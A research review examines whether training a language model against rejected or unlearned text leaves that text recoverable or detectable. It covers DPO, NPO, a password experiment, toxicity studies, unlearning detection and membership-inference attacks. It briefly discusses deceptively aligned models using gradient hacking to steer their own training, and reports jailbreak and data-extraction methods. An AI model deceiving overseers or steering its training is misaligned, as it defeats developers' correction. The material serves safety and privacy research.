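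The researchers picked 20 prompts that led models to invent many package names, then tested the models on 40 new rewordings of those prompts. The table shows the share of package names that were invented and the average score on four coding benchmarks, for a model with 7 billion weights and one with 16 billion.

| Method | Invented names, 7B | Coding score, 7B | Invented names, 16B | Coding score, 16B |
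|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| NPO | 14.2% | 66.1 | 17.6% | 76.2 |
| Full method | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |
| Full method without NPO | 12.1% | 68.1 | 24.1% | 64.0 |
| Full method without training on real names | 12.4% | 68.7 | 7.1% | 62.0 |

The full method cut the rate by 88% in the smaller model and 78% in the larger one. In the smaller model, training only on real names did as well as training only against nonexistent ones, so the reduction did not always depend on negative updates. In the larger model, NPO accounted for almost all of the reduction, but without training on real names the coding score fell by 15 points.

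A loss that only lowers the probability of unwanted text does not determine what the model will write instead. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the same problem in preference training. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so if training lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, answers outside the training data must become more likely. Training on real package names shifts the lost probability to those names. For a prompt about Python web frameworks, the probabilities of the invented names "wsgi" and "asgi" fell towards zero, while those of two real packages rose close to one.

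Spracklen and colleagues describe the method as removing the failure from the weights, but they measured only the models' output and token probabilities. The change also spread beyond package names. In the smaller model, the KL divergence from the original was 1.42 on package questions, 0.08 on code, and 0.99 on ordinary instructions. The method also needs a reliable list of real packages. If an attacker registers an invented name before the developer saves a copy of the index, training will reinforce the malicious package.

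The model made up these names itself, and looking each one up in the index adds only one bit of information, so the experiment is close to case A. The names are also not secrets. An experiment on them can show that token-level NPO changes a habit, but not what the same loss would do with a password the model had read in a file.

#### Seeking out bad answers

Because reinforcement learning acts directly only on answers that the model writes, it finds fewer bad answers to train against as they become rarer. A failure that occurs once in a million answers still occurs thousands of times in a product that handles billions of requests. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore trained a second model, the sampler, to produce bad answers on purpose. Its target is

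$$\sigma(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-\kappa\, r(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of an answer under the main model, $r(y)$ is its score from a reward model, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. With $\kappa = 1$, an answer that scores −5 gets about 22,000 times the weight of an equally probable answer that scores +5. The main model then runs gradient ascent on the sampler's answers, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on its own.

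The researchers first tried this on DistilGPT2, a very small model, which had to continue "This man is a" with two tokens. Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swear word or similar term. Under standard reinforcement learning, that probability fell quickly and then levelled off. With the sampler, it kept falling to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

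Zhao and colleagues then trained models of 135 million and about 1 billion weights on 20,000 prompts, some of them hostile. At the same average quality, the new method produced fewer very bad answers, even though it made half as many updates to the main model. They counted an answer as very bad if it scored below a threshold on the reward model used in training, so the results leave out bad answers that the reward model scored too high. The new method also seemed more resistant to automatically generated jailbreaks, but that test used only ten prompts. In settings that needed more training, standard methods with twice the training did much better than the new one.

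The factor $p(y)$ keeps the sampler close to text that the main model might plausibly write, which limits the danger in case B. A random 16-token password has a log-probability of −52 nats. Even if the reward model had learned to give that password a very low score, ten points of reward at $\kappa = 1$ would offset only 10 of those nats. The same reward would more than offset the 9.2 nats for a four-digit code. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the sampler is a model trained to be harmful. Someone could steal or leak it, which could do serious damage if the model is capable.

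#### Lower toxicity with nearly the same weights

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) identified groups of weights in GPT-2 that promote toxic words. DPO made the model's text less toxic but barely changed these weights or any others. Every block of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Many tiny changes together had led the model to avoid toxic output, and researchers could still use the toxic weights to draw out toxic text.

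*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) traced the effect in several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to four groups of neurons. DPO turns down the groups that push the output towards toxic words and turns up those that push it away from them. Both studies concern case A, since the models had learned toxic language in pretraining. They support the claim that DPO changes behaviour, but they are evidence against the claim that it removes what the models learned. Later fine-tuning can bring suppressed material back.

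### Toxic text in pretraining

If preference training leaves the toxic weights in place, a developer might want the model to have a clear concept of toxicity, so that later training can act on it precisely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. A model represents concepts as directions in its activations, and these directions overlap because the model has more concepts than dimensions. In a small artificial model, they found that a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, and that the overlap shrank as they added more examples of it.

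They then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the same amount of filtered web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts from the Toxigen benchmark.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
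| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it, but after every treatment it was less toxic. DPO lowered the toxicity score by 22 points in the model with 4chan text and by only 2.5 points in the model without it. DPO harmed general ability, measured by loss on ordinary web text, almost equally in both models. Steering shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it generates text. Strong steering raised the web-text loss more than DPO did, from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model. The benefit of steering peaked at 10% 4chan text and shrank at higher proportions.

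Resistance to jailbreaks improved less. Without steering, automated attacks succeeded on about 80% of 200 harmful requests for both models. With strong steering, they succeeded on 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the other.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found a related trade-off in 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each. They removed web pages that a classifier rated as toxic, using several thresholds. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising it, even after fine-tuning on that task. The strictest filter, which left 61% of the data, lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average, though the researchers note that the smaller amount of data may explain this. When they instead removed the 8% of pages rated least toxic, the resulting model was the best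 at recognising toxic text on every dataset, and its question-answering scores rose by 1.7%.

Both studies exposed the models to toxic text through ordinary pretraining, so they do not show that exposure through negative updates helps. They suggest that negative updates work better on text the model already knows well, which is a reason to use them in case A.

Other evidence shows that exposure to harmful text has a downside. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that further pretraining aimed at reducing toxicity made models less toxic in unprompted text, but a suitable prompt could still bring out toxic text. It raised the question of whether a model can ever fully forget what it learned in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that tendencies from pretraining persist through fine-tuning and DPO. After those stages, models pretrained on extra text about AI systems behaving well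 were better aligned than models without it. By the same logic, bad material in pretraining could leave lasting tendencies that toxicity scores do not capture. Experiments with refusal training after token filtering, where developers keep dangerous text out of pretraining, can help test whether a model needs the exposure at all.

Toxicity is also a broad category, which a model learns from many examples, none of which matters individually. A model needs a concept of passwords to withhold them, and it can learn that concept from ordinary public text. Seeing a specific working password adds almost nothing to the concept, and that password is the only part of what it learns from that could do harm if remembered.

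## The case that negative examples teach what they forbid

Roger worries that a model may memorise a text to avoid it. This worry depends on the assumption that, once the text is in the weights, the part of the network that lowers the text's probability in one context could raise it in another.

### A memory with a sign

Roger illustrates the idea with a small circuit that a neural network could contain. One part is a memory, which takes the tokens so far and returns the next token of any stored text that begins that way. Another part reads the context and produces either +1 or −1. The circuit multiplies the two, and the result raises or lowers the raw score of the stored token:

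$$\text{score} = s(\text{context}) \times m(\text{token} \mid \text{tokens so far})$$

Here $s$ is the sign and $m$ is the strength of the memory's signal, which is zero for any token that doesn't continue a stored text. While DPO trains against a password, $s$ is −1 and the correct token's score drops. The training data never pairs that password with a sign of +1. But the memory works the same way with either sign, so if other training teaches the network to use +1 in some contexts, it will output the stored password with high probability in those contexts.

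A network that did this perfectly would leak badly. Suppose DPO has lowered the probability of each correct token in a 16-token password from 1/26 to 0.0017, roughly where it stops pushing the probability down at $\beta = 0.1$. This circuit needs a memory signal of about 3.2 to do that. Reversing the signal's sign gives each correct token a probability of about 49%, and the whole password a probability of about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in $4 \times 10^{22}$ by chance. These numbers are calculated from the diagram and do not describe any real network.

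A real network doesn't have to build such a circuit. It could suppress a password by recognising most of it and blocking a single token, which requires storing very little of the text. It could also store the password in its last layer as a fixed reduction in certain scores, which another context could not flip into an increase. So the argument shows that negative knowledge is possible, but finding out whether training produces it takes an experiment.

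### Two ways the text could surface

*LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* describes two routes from the weights to the model's output. One, which the experiment does not test, requires a model with goals of its own. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want during training while pursuing something else, and gradient hacking is the hypothetical skill of steering one's own training. A model capable of both could use a rejected text to add a useful fact to what it knows.

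The other route doesn't require the model to have hidden goals. If someone asks the model for code with a bug in it, or the model prompts itself to write some during a longer task, it could draw on the bugs it learned to avoid. Small differences from the prompts used in training could grow as the model keeps prompting itself.

Roger thinks a model is more likely to learn to recall rejected text if that text sometimes contains useful information. For example, a rejected answer might include a correct function that appears nowhere else in the training data. If the developer later trains the model to write correct functions, that training rewards it for recalling the function from the rejected answer. This is mostly harmless when the developer wants the function. But the model might learn a general habit of recalling rejected text, and apply it to a password or security flaw that the developer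 never wanted it to repeat.

### The password experiment

The experiment imitates this second route. Roger used Pythia-160M, a language model with about 160 million weights, and passwords of 16 tokens drawn from 26 possibilities. Each password followed one of two prefixes, the word "regular" or the word "reverse". There were three kinds of password:

| Kind | Number | After "regular" | After "reverse" |
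|---|---|---|---|
| Useful negatives | 2,432, each repeated 60 times | Trained against | Trained to produce |
| Held-out negatives | 128, each repeated 60 times | Trained against | No training |
| Random passwords | Many, never repeated | Trained to produce | No training |

The relevant negatives are the held-out ones, which are random strings that appear in training only as text to avoid. This makes them a clean example of case B. The useful negatives correspond to the correct function in the rejected answer.

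Training had three phases. In phase 1, the model learned the format by ordinary fine-tuning on 8,192 random passwords after "regular", until it gave each of the 26 tokens a probability of about 1/26. Phase 2 used only DPO, on pairs in which the preferred answer was a random password and the rejected answer was one of the 2,560 negatives. The phase 1 model served as the reference, and Roger froze half of the network in phase 2.

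Phase 3 continued DPO, with a weight of 1, and ordinary fine-tuning on random passwords after "regular", with a weight of 0.2. It added ordinary fine-tuning, also with a weight of 0.2, that taught the model to write the useful negatives after "reverse".

The model could satisfy phase 3 in two ways. It could learn which 2,432 passwords belong after "reverse", or it could learn a rule that "reverse" calls for whatever "regular" forbids. Only the rule would affect the held-out passwords. To see which happened, Roger measured how probable the model found them after "reverse", a combination that never occurred in training:

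$$\max_{t}\; \frac{1}{NL} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_t(\text{token } l \text{ of password } n)$$

The sums average the log-probability over $N = 128$ held-out passwords and $L = 16$ tokens, and $t$ runs over the measurements taken during phase 3. The final score is therefore the best average measured in that phase. Without any memorisation, it should be about $\log(1/26)$, or −3.26.

Over eight runs, each with its own randomly generated passwords, the likelihood of the held-out tokens averaged 13% higher than chance. A t-test gave a p-value below 0.0003, so the result is unlikely to come from luck with particular passwords. Since the model was trained on these passwords only as rejected answers, the negative updates must have carried some information about them into what it wrote after "reverse".

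### What a 13% gain amounts to

The 13% gain is a geometric mean per token, equivalent to raising the probability of a correct token from 0.0385 to about 0.0435. The gains multiply over 16 tokens, so a typical held-out password became about $1.13^{16} \approx 7$ times as likely as chance, rising from 1 in $4 \times 10^{22}$ to about 1 in $6 \times 10^{21}$. Someone drawing a million passwords a second from the model would still need around 200 million years to expect a match. The model leaked about 2.8 of the password's 75 bits.

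The perfect circuit would have done far better. If DPO had suppressed the held-out passwords to 0.0017 per token, as in the example above, a 13% gain would be about 4% of the fully reversed signal.

An average can hide an uneven leak, though. A model that fully recalled five of the 128 held-out passwords and stayed at chance on the other 123 would score about the same as one that leaned very slightly towards the right token on all of them. Only the first model would be a serious problem, for the five people whose passwords it recalled. Roger reports only the average, which fits either case. The slight lean seems the more likely explanation for such a small and consistent effect, but a breakdown by password would easily settle the question.

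### How special the conditions are

Using the best moment of phase 3 biases the result upward, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually a little above the true value. Roger tested for this bias by applying the same measure to random passwords, which no model can predict. The result was slightly below chance, so the bias does not explain the 13%.

The choice of the best moment also matters because the effect is temporary. In the individual runs, the held-out passwords rise above the chance level only for a time during phase 3. One follow-up Roger would like to see is a setup in which the network keeps using negative knowledge instead of doing so only temporarily. A natural reading is that the model starts with the general rule because it is quick to learn, then replaces it with the specific list as training continues. If so, a developer who trained to the end would release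 a model without the leak, while one who stopped early might not.

The effect also disappeared when held-out passwords made up 25% or more of the negatives, so it occurred only when the model was later trained to produce more than three quarters of the text it had been trained against. In ordinary safety training, developers do not usually teach a model to write most of what they have just taught it to avoid. The closest real parallel is correct code inside rejected answers, but nobody has measured how often such code is later rewarded.

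The two prefixes were also necessary, since the held-out passwords did not rise above chance without them. In a deployed model, the context that separates "avoid this" from "use this" would be less clear-cut, such as a change of topic or a different user.

*LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* freezes the later half of the network because the network may otherwise memorise the passwords in its unembedding layer, the final layer, which turns activations into a score for each token. Information stored there cannot be put to another use, because no later layer can reverse its sign. Freezing the later half forces the network to store the passwords in earlier layers, so the later half can process them differently depending on the prefix.

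That explanation also resolves an inconsistency. The method description and a figure caption say that the second half of the network was frozen, but one sentence in the results says the first half. That sentence is almost certainly a slip, because freezing the first half would leave the unembedding layer free to memorise, which the freeze was meant to prevent. The distinction matters to anyone repeating the experiment and to developers, since ordinary preference training usually leaves the last layers free to change. Roger expected the freeze to matter less in much larger networks.

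The experiment offers limited support for that expectation. Only some of the Pythia models showed the effect. Roger later added Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, about 9 and 18 times the size of the main model, and still reported the effect in only some models. If the effect had grown steadily with size, it would be a much more pressing worry for the models that companies now release.

It is also unclear whether the result carries over to reinforcement learning. Roger expected long RLHF runs to match DPO, but *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) gives some reason to doubt this. Models trained with RLHF were much less likely to memorise the data used for the reward model and for reinforcement learning than models fine-tuned directly on that data. Models trained directly on preference pairs with identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO, were more likely to repeat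 their training data than models trained with RLHF. The comparison covers preference data as a whole, so it does not measure how much models keep from the rejected responses.

### Roger's caveats and the readers' replies

*LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* calls the setup a "worst-case toy setting" and makes no claim about what happens in practice. It also distinguishes the result from the "Waluigi effect", a hypothesis that language models become more likely to break a rule after being taught to follow it. That hypothesis concerns behaviour learned in pretraining, whereas the password experiment concerns information that exists only in rejected examples. Roger wanted to see a setup with a larger and lasting effect, a demonstration on realistic tasks, and a study of what happens inside the network.

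One reader of the post suggested that a model trained this way learns not only to keep quiet but also that "these are the things to avoid saying", which could make the whole group easier to single out. This fits the experiment well. The model had been trained to suppress both the useful negatives and the held-out negatives, and training it to produce most of the group made the rest slightly more likely too.

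Another reader compared the result with research on out-of-context meta-learning, in which a model trains on one set of documents and on a second set that requires knowledge from some of them. The model then starts using the information in the first set more generally, including documents that the second set never drew on. On this account, the negative update stores the text and ordinary training on related text brings it out, so a preference run that looks safe when it ends could become a problem after later fine-tuning. The author agreed that the technique was of the same kind and said that the earlier research had probably influenced the design.

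The author also doubted that his own diagram matched a real network so precisely, because the diagram generalises perfectly and the trained model clearly does not. The prefixes give the network a direction that separates "regular" from "reverse", but the multiplication step probably does not exist in that form. He found it natural that the model could recall the useful negatives but odd that it could recall the held-out ones at all, and he wondered whether the signal was leaking into neighbouring directions. He recommended studying the mechanism with passwords of one or two tokens from a much larger alphabet, since it is hard to trace how a network stores 16 tokens in sequence. But he was unsure whether the effect would still appear with shorter passwords, because complicated memorisation may be what gives the two groups a common structure.

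### Tests on other models

Nobody appears to have published a larger replication of the password experiment in the three and a half years since. Compute is not the obstacle, since each original run took about 20 minutes on a single A100, a chip for training AI models, and the whole project took about 30 hours of chip time.

The closest later test is Yang, Liu and Li (2026), *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*. They invented 100 private identifiers and wrote preference pairs in which the preferred answer withheld an identifier and the rejected answer revealed it. They mixed these with 1,000 ordinary pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, then ran 100 steps of DPO on two of Google's small Gemma models, with the same $\beta = 0.1$ that Roger used. They then gave each model the beginning of an identifier and measured the average log-probability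 per token of the rest.

| Pairs with a revealed identifier | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8.0 | −7.3 |
| 269 | −9.5 | −11.8 |
| 538 | −9.7 | −12.6 |
| 1,076 | −10.6 | −31.9 |

Yang and colleagues interpret lower values as a weaker sign of memorisation, but that interpretation is doubtful here. The models in the first row had never trained on the identifiers, so their scores are the baseline for no memorisation. The larger model in the last row gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 70 trillion because training on the identifiers changed how it treats them, not because it has memorised less than a model that never trained on them.

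The model may have learned to recognise the 100 particular identifiers, as Roger's argument predicts, or to avoid anything shaped like an identifier, which would reveal nothing about any of them. Testing it on identifiers that never appeared in training would distinguish these possibilities, but the evaluation used only the original 100. The smallest privacy dataset left out 17 of them, so comparing those with the other 83 would have given some evidence.

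Yang and colleagues also had no equivalent of phase 3. They found that DPO makes a revealed identifier less likely, but did not test whether the identifier becomes more likely in some other context. Their experiment therefore repeats only the first half of Roger's, on a somewhat larger model.

### Code labelled "do not use"

Another experiment is often cited in support of the same view. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, on several versions of a dataset. In one version, code with security flaws looked like normal code, and in another it came with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Other versions replaced the flawed code with prose about security flaws, or with passing mentions of them in fiction and news. Every version also included clean code. The model then answered new requests for database queries,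 file handling and login code.

| Fine-tuning data | Answers with flawed code | Answers with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Flawed code, no label | 83.3% | 0% |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about flaws | 33.3% | 12% |
| Indirect mentions | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The warnings made almost no difference. Enkhbayar concludes that developers should treat every training example as a positive one, whatever label it carries.

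This is sound advice for ordinary training, but the experiment contains no negative update. The model learned by next-token prediction, which raises the probability of every token in the text, including the flawed code and the warning in front of it. Nothing in the loss marks the code as something to avoid. To the training process, "DO NOT USE" is just a few more tokens to predict. In terms of probabilities, for a request $x$, the training raises both factors of

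$$p(\text{warning}, \text{code} \mid x) = p(\text{warning} \mid x) \times p(\text{code} \mid \text{warning}, x)$$

and the result is a model that writes a warning and then flawed code. That is exactly what happened, since every answer from the model trained on labelled code included the warning text. The model copied the form of its training examples. It did not pass off flawed code as good code, and the experiment does not show what it would have written if something had kept the warning out of its answers.

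Roger had already distinguished negative knowledge from a related technique, used in Decision Transformers and in language models trained on text with a quality label in front. These models learn from bad examples by ordinary prediction and rely on the label to keep good and bad apart. Their training makes bad text more likely after a bad label, so the bad text will leak if the model gives the label too little weight. Leakage from negative updates would instead require a model capable enough to generalise from a prefix to all the text it had learned to avoid.

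The warning-label experiment also belongs mostly to case A. The model wrote flawed code in 16.7% of its answers before any fine-tuning, so the training strengthened a habit it already had. A password that appeared nowhere else would test whether the model can learn something new from such examples.

The rates are uncertain because the sample may have been small. Enkhbayar gives no sample size, but all six rates for flawed code are consistent with 30 answers per condition, or a multiple of 30 (76.7% is 23 out of 30). If there were 30, the true rate for labelled code could plausibly be anywhere between about 59% and 88%. That range is clearly above the untouched model's rate, but the warnings could still have had a moderate effect. The increase from 16.7% to 33.3% after reading prose would be from 5 answers to 10, which could easily be chance.

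To explain the result, Enkhbayar examined a second model, Gemma-2-2B, with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features. One feature linked to running code had an activation of 150 to 180 when the model produced flawed code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it produced safe code. Enkhbayar infers that the model does not distinguish describing a flaw from committing one. The shared feature resembles the shared memory in Roger's diagram, which serves both contexts that forbid a text and contexts that call for it. But the answers with and without a warning all contained flawed code, so a feature that responds to flawed code would be active in both cases even if the model understood the warning and represented it elsewhere.

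The paper also contradicts itself on whether a prompt can undo the effect. According to its introduction, all the prompts failed, but a later passage reports that telling the model its training may have been compromised cut the rate of flawed code to zero. In the same tests, a prompt saying that security didn't matter raised the rate from 7% to 20%. The 7% starting rate is hard to reconcile with the 76.7% measured earlier.

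In *Believe It or Not*, a much larger study of ordinary fine-tuning, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model then applied such claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Telling the trained model that it had just been trained on something false, and asking what it really believed, lowered the belief only slightly. Claims that plainly contradicted basic knowledge, like gravity following an inverse cube law, held up less well under challenge. The warning came in a prompt after training, not as a label in the training text, and here too every gradient step made the text more likely.

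## Whether rejected or unlearned text leaves a trace

The least revealing trace is evidence that a developer ran unlearning on the model. Evidence of membership reveals more, because it shows that training used a particular text. The most serious trace is the content itself, recovered by someone who did not already have it. For text used only as a rejected example, the main evidence that content can be recovered is Roger's password experiment, which leaked less than 3 of a password's 75 bits. There is much stronger evidence that unlearning and membership can be detected.

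### Signs that a model was unlearned

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, tested whether unlearning is visible from outside. They made four chat models with 7 to 34 billion weights forget WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They used two methods, NPO and RMU. RMU trains the model to produce a fixed random pattern of activations when it reads the dangerous material.

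They then asked each original model and its unlearned version the same questions, and trained a small classifier to tell which version had written an answer. Half of the classifier's training questions were hazardous and half came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table shows how often the classifier was right on new questions, given only the text of the answers. Guessing would score 50%.

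| Model | RMU, hazardous questions | RMU, general knowledge | RMU, ordinary chat | NPO, ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 99.4% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 99.2% |

The classifier detected NPO from a model's text almost every time, whatever the question. This was partly because NPO can damage a model. It cut Yi-34B's MMLU score from 72% to 42%, and a developer would be unlikely to release a model in that state. But Qwen2.5-14B lost only about 5 points and was just as easy to detect. RMU lowered each model's score by 1 to 4 points and was harder to detect from text. When the classifier used the models' final activations instead, it detected RMU at least 98% of the time, even on ordinary chat.

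Detection from text failed for RMU on the smallest model when the questions were unrelated to the forgotten subject. It also became less reliable when the classifier was trained on one model and tested on another. In the main tests, the classifier was trained on labelled answers from the same unlearned model it was judging, which an outsider would rarely have. Classifiers trained on the activations of Zephyr, Qwen or Yi were right 75% to 99% of the time on the other models, but one trained on Llama's activations was right 49% to 58% of the time.

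Chen and colleagues could also tell from an unlearned model's output probabilities, more than 70% of the time, whether a prompt touched on the forgotten material. This identifies a subject, such as hazardous biology, but not a particular document. The subject may not be secret, since a developer who removes weapons knowledge may announce it. The bigger risk is that an attacker can use the method to find which openly released models are worth fine-tuning further. All of this concerns knowledge from pretraining (case A).

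### Why an unusually low probability stands out

Membership tests usually look for text to which a model assigns unexpectedly high probability. A negative update lowers the text's probability, which still moves it away from what it would otherwise be.

A low probability alone does not show that a text was rejected, because a model gives the same tiny probability to every random password it has never seen. Rejected text can be detected by the ratio $p/r$ of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. For a password that training never touched, the ratio should stay fairly close to 1. If DPO pushes a rejected password 50 nats below the reference, which $\beta = 0.1$ permits, the ratio falls to about 1 in $5 \times 10^{21}$.

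The same reasoning applies to known text, where the unlearned model is compared with one retrained without that text. The retrained model may still predict some withdrawn examples well, like the circles described by Triantafillou and colleagues, so an unlearned model that gives them extremely low probability differs from a model that never saw them. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this over-unlearning, and calls the opposite failure, where the text remains too likely, under-unlearning.

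They measured both with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a tester takes one text that was in the training data and one that was not, and a test gives each a score. AUROC is the probability that the text from the training data gets the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 is informative too, since the tester can reverse the scores. Lee and colleagues compared an unlearned model with a retrained one as follows:

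$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The retrained model normally scores about 0.5. An unlearned model that scores 0.9 would have a leak of +0.8, which indicates over-unlearning, and one that scores 0.1 would have a leak of −0.8, which indicates under-unlearning.

One study used eight methods to make models with 7 billion weights forget either the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. It measured leaks with a membership test, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data, and only one method avoided a severe leak. NPO often failed on this measure, though it was among the best at stopping the models from reproducing the text and answering questions about it. The exact figures are less certain than the pattern because the test's results can vary a good deal with the sample of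 texts, as *EvoMU* (2026) notes.

### Detecting a particular rejected answer

The ratio to the reference model is also the basis of the test that Feng and colleagues designed for preference data. Their test treats a preferred answer as likely to come from the training data if $p_+/r_+$ is high, and a rejected answer as likely to if $p/r$ is low. For a whole preference pair it uses the difference:

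$$\Delta = \frac{p_+}{r_+} - \frac{p}{r}$$

They trained models with DPO and with PPO on two datasets and checked whether the test could separate the training pairs from held-out ones. The Stack Exchange pairs are answers to programming questions, where the answer with more votes is preferred. The IMDB pairs are continuations of film reviews, where the more positive one is preferred. The reference was the fine-tuned model from just before preference training. These are the AUROC figures for Mistral-7B (version 0.1):

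| Dataset and target | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, preferred answer | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Stack Exchange, rejected answer | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Stack Exchange, whole pair | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| IMDB, preferred answer | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| IMDB, rejected answer | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| IMDB, whole pair | 0.56 | 0.51 |

So about three times in four, the test picks out the rejected Stack Exchange answer that DPO trained on. The pair is easier to detect than either answer alone because the DPO loss depends on the gap between the two answers, so measuring that gap comes close to measuring the pair's training loss. PPO leaves almost no trace, as one would expect, since the language model never trains on the rejected answer itself.

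The IMDB figures are low because the task is easier. Mistral-7B could tell preferred from rejected reviews more than 90% of the time after training on a fifth of the data. Once a model handles all such pairs well, the pairs it trained on no longer look different from the rest. Among GPT-2 models, the AUROC for rejected answers fell from 0.71 in the smallest to 0.64 in the largest on IMDB, but rose from 0.75 to 0.79 on Stack Exchange, the harder task. Predicting a random password is more like the Stack Exchange task because general skill doesn't help, so a bigger model may offer little protection.

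The test needs access to the base model and to raw probabilities. Feng and colleagues consider this realistic because many organisations align openly released models for their own use, but they say closed models still need a different method. The reference does not have to be the exact base model. When they tested Open-llama-7b with the smaller 3b version as the reference, the AUROC for Stack Exchange pairs was 0.88, compared with 0.91 with the proper reference. Comparing against a reference still matters a great deal. Six existing membership tests, not designed for preference data, scored only 0.55 to 0.63 on the same rejected answers from Mistral-7B.

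The fine-tuned Mistral model already scored 0.61 on rejected answers before any preference training. The training and held-out answers may have differed in some way that the test detected, in which case DPO would account for less of the 0.76 than it seems to. But the PPO model, which went through the same fine-tuning, scored only 0.52. Feng and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

A later study, *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), supports the main finding. It ran the same test on newer models after ordinary DPO on a set of assistant conversations. The scores were 0.74 for Qwen-3-4B, 0.70 for Llama-3-8B and 0.65 for Gemma-2-2B. The score fell to about 0.5 when the researchers instead trained on pairs that another model wrote in reply to public prompts. The private answers influenced only which new answer was preferred and were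 not in the training data.

Preference data seems more exposed than pretraining data, because it comes late in training and developers often go through it several times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights to run one of the strongest known membership tests. When models made one pass over an amount of data typical for their size, AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.70. For one model, two passes over half as much data raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74. Examples that came late in training also tended to be easier to detect.

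#### Private identifiers in rejected answers

None of these preference datasets contained a planted secret. The nearest test of case B is an experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which the rejected answers revealed invented private identifiers. On the larger of their two models, they compared pairs that DPO had used with available pairs that it had never used. When the data contained no identifier pairs, the AUROC for telling used from unused ordinary pairs was 0.80. For identifier pairs, it was 0.47, 0.54 and 0.49 at the three dataset sizes, which is chance. For ordinary pairs, it was still 0.81 when the data contained the most identifier pairs.

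On its face, this suggests that a rejected secret leaves no sign of membership, even though the same training had made the identifiers far less likely. Both results make sense if DPO suppressed anything shaped like an identifier, so that the strings used in training looked just like the others.

The data are too limited to settle the question. Each comparison used between 17 and 55 pairs on each side, with three training runs per condition, and at one dataset size the standard deviation between runs was 0.14. Some identifiers also appeared in several rows, so an unused pair may have contained an identifier from a pair used in training.

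### From membership to content

A defender of negative updates can reply that detecting a text is much easier than recovering it. Someone running a membership test must already have the text, as *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out, and learns only whether it was used in training. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), extracting a text from a model proves that it was in the training data, but a text can be in the training data without being extractable. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation in their own models between how easily they could detect a text and how easily they could extract it. A score of 0.76 on rejected answers therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model would write them.

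There is some evidence that preference training can store whole texts. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, researchers trained two Gemma models with identity preference optimization on synthetic programs. Given the start of a program, the models reproduced the next part almost exactly for 18% and 20% of the examples, not counting matches that an untrained model also produced. When the same kind of data went through a reward model instead, the rate was 0.9%. But all the examples tested in these experiments were preferred answers, which training had made more likely. A second dataset included rejected examples, but the researchers measured memorisation only on the preferred ones.

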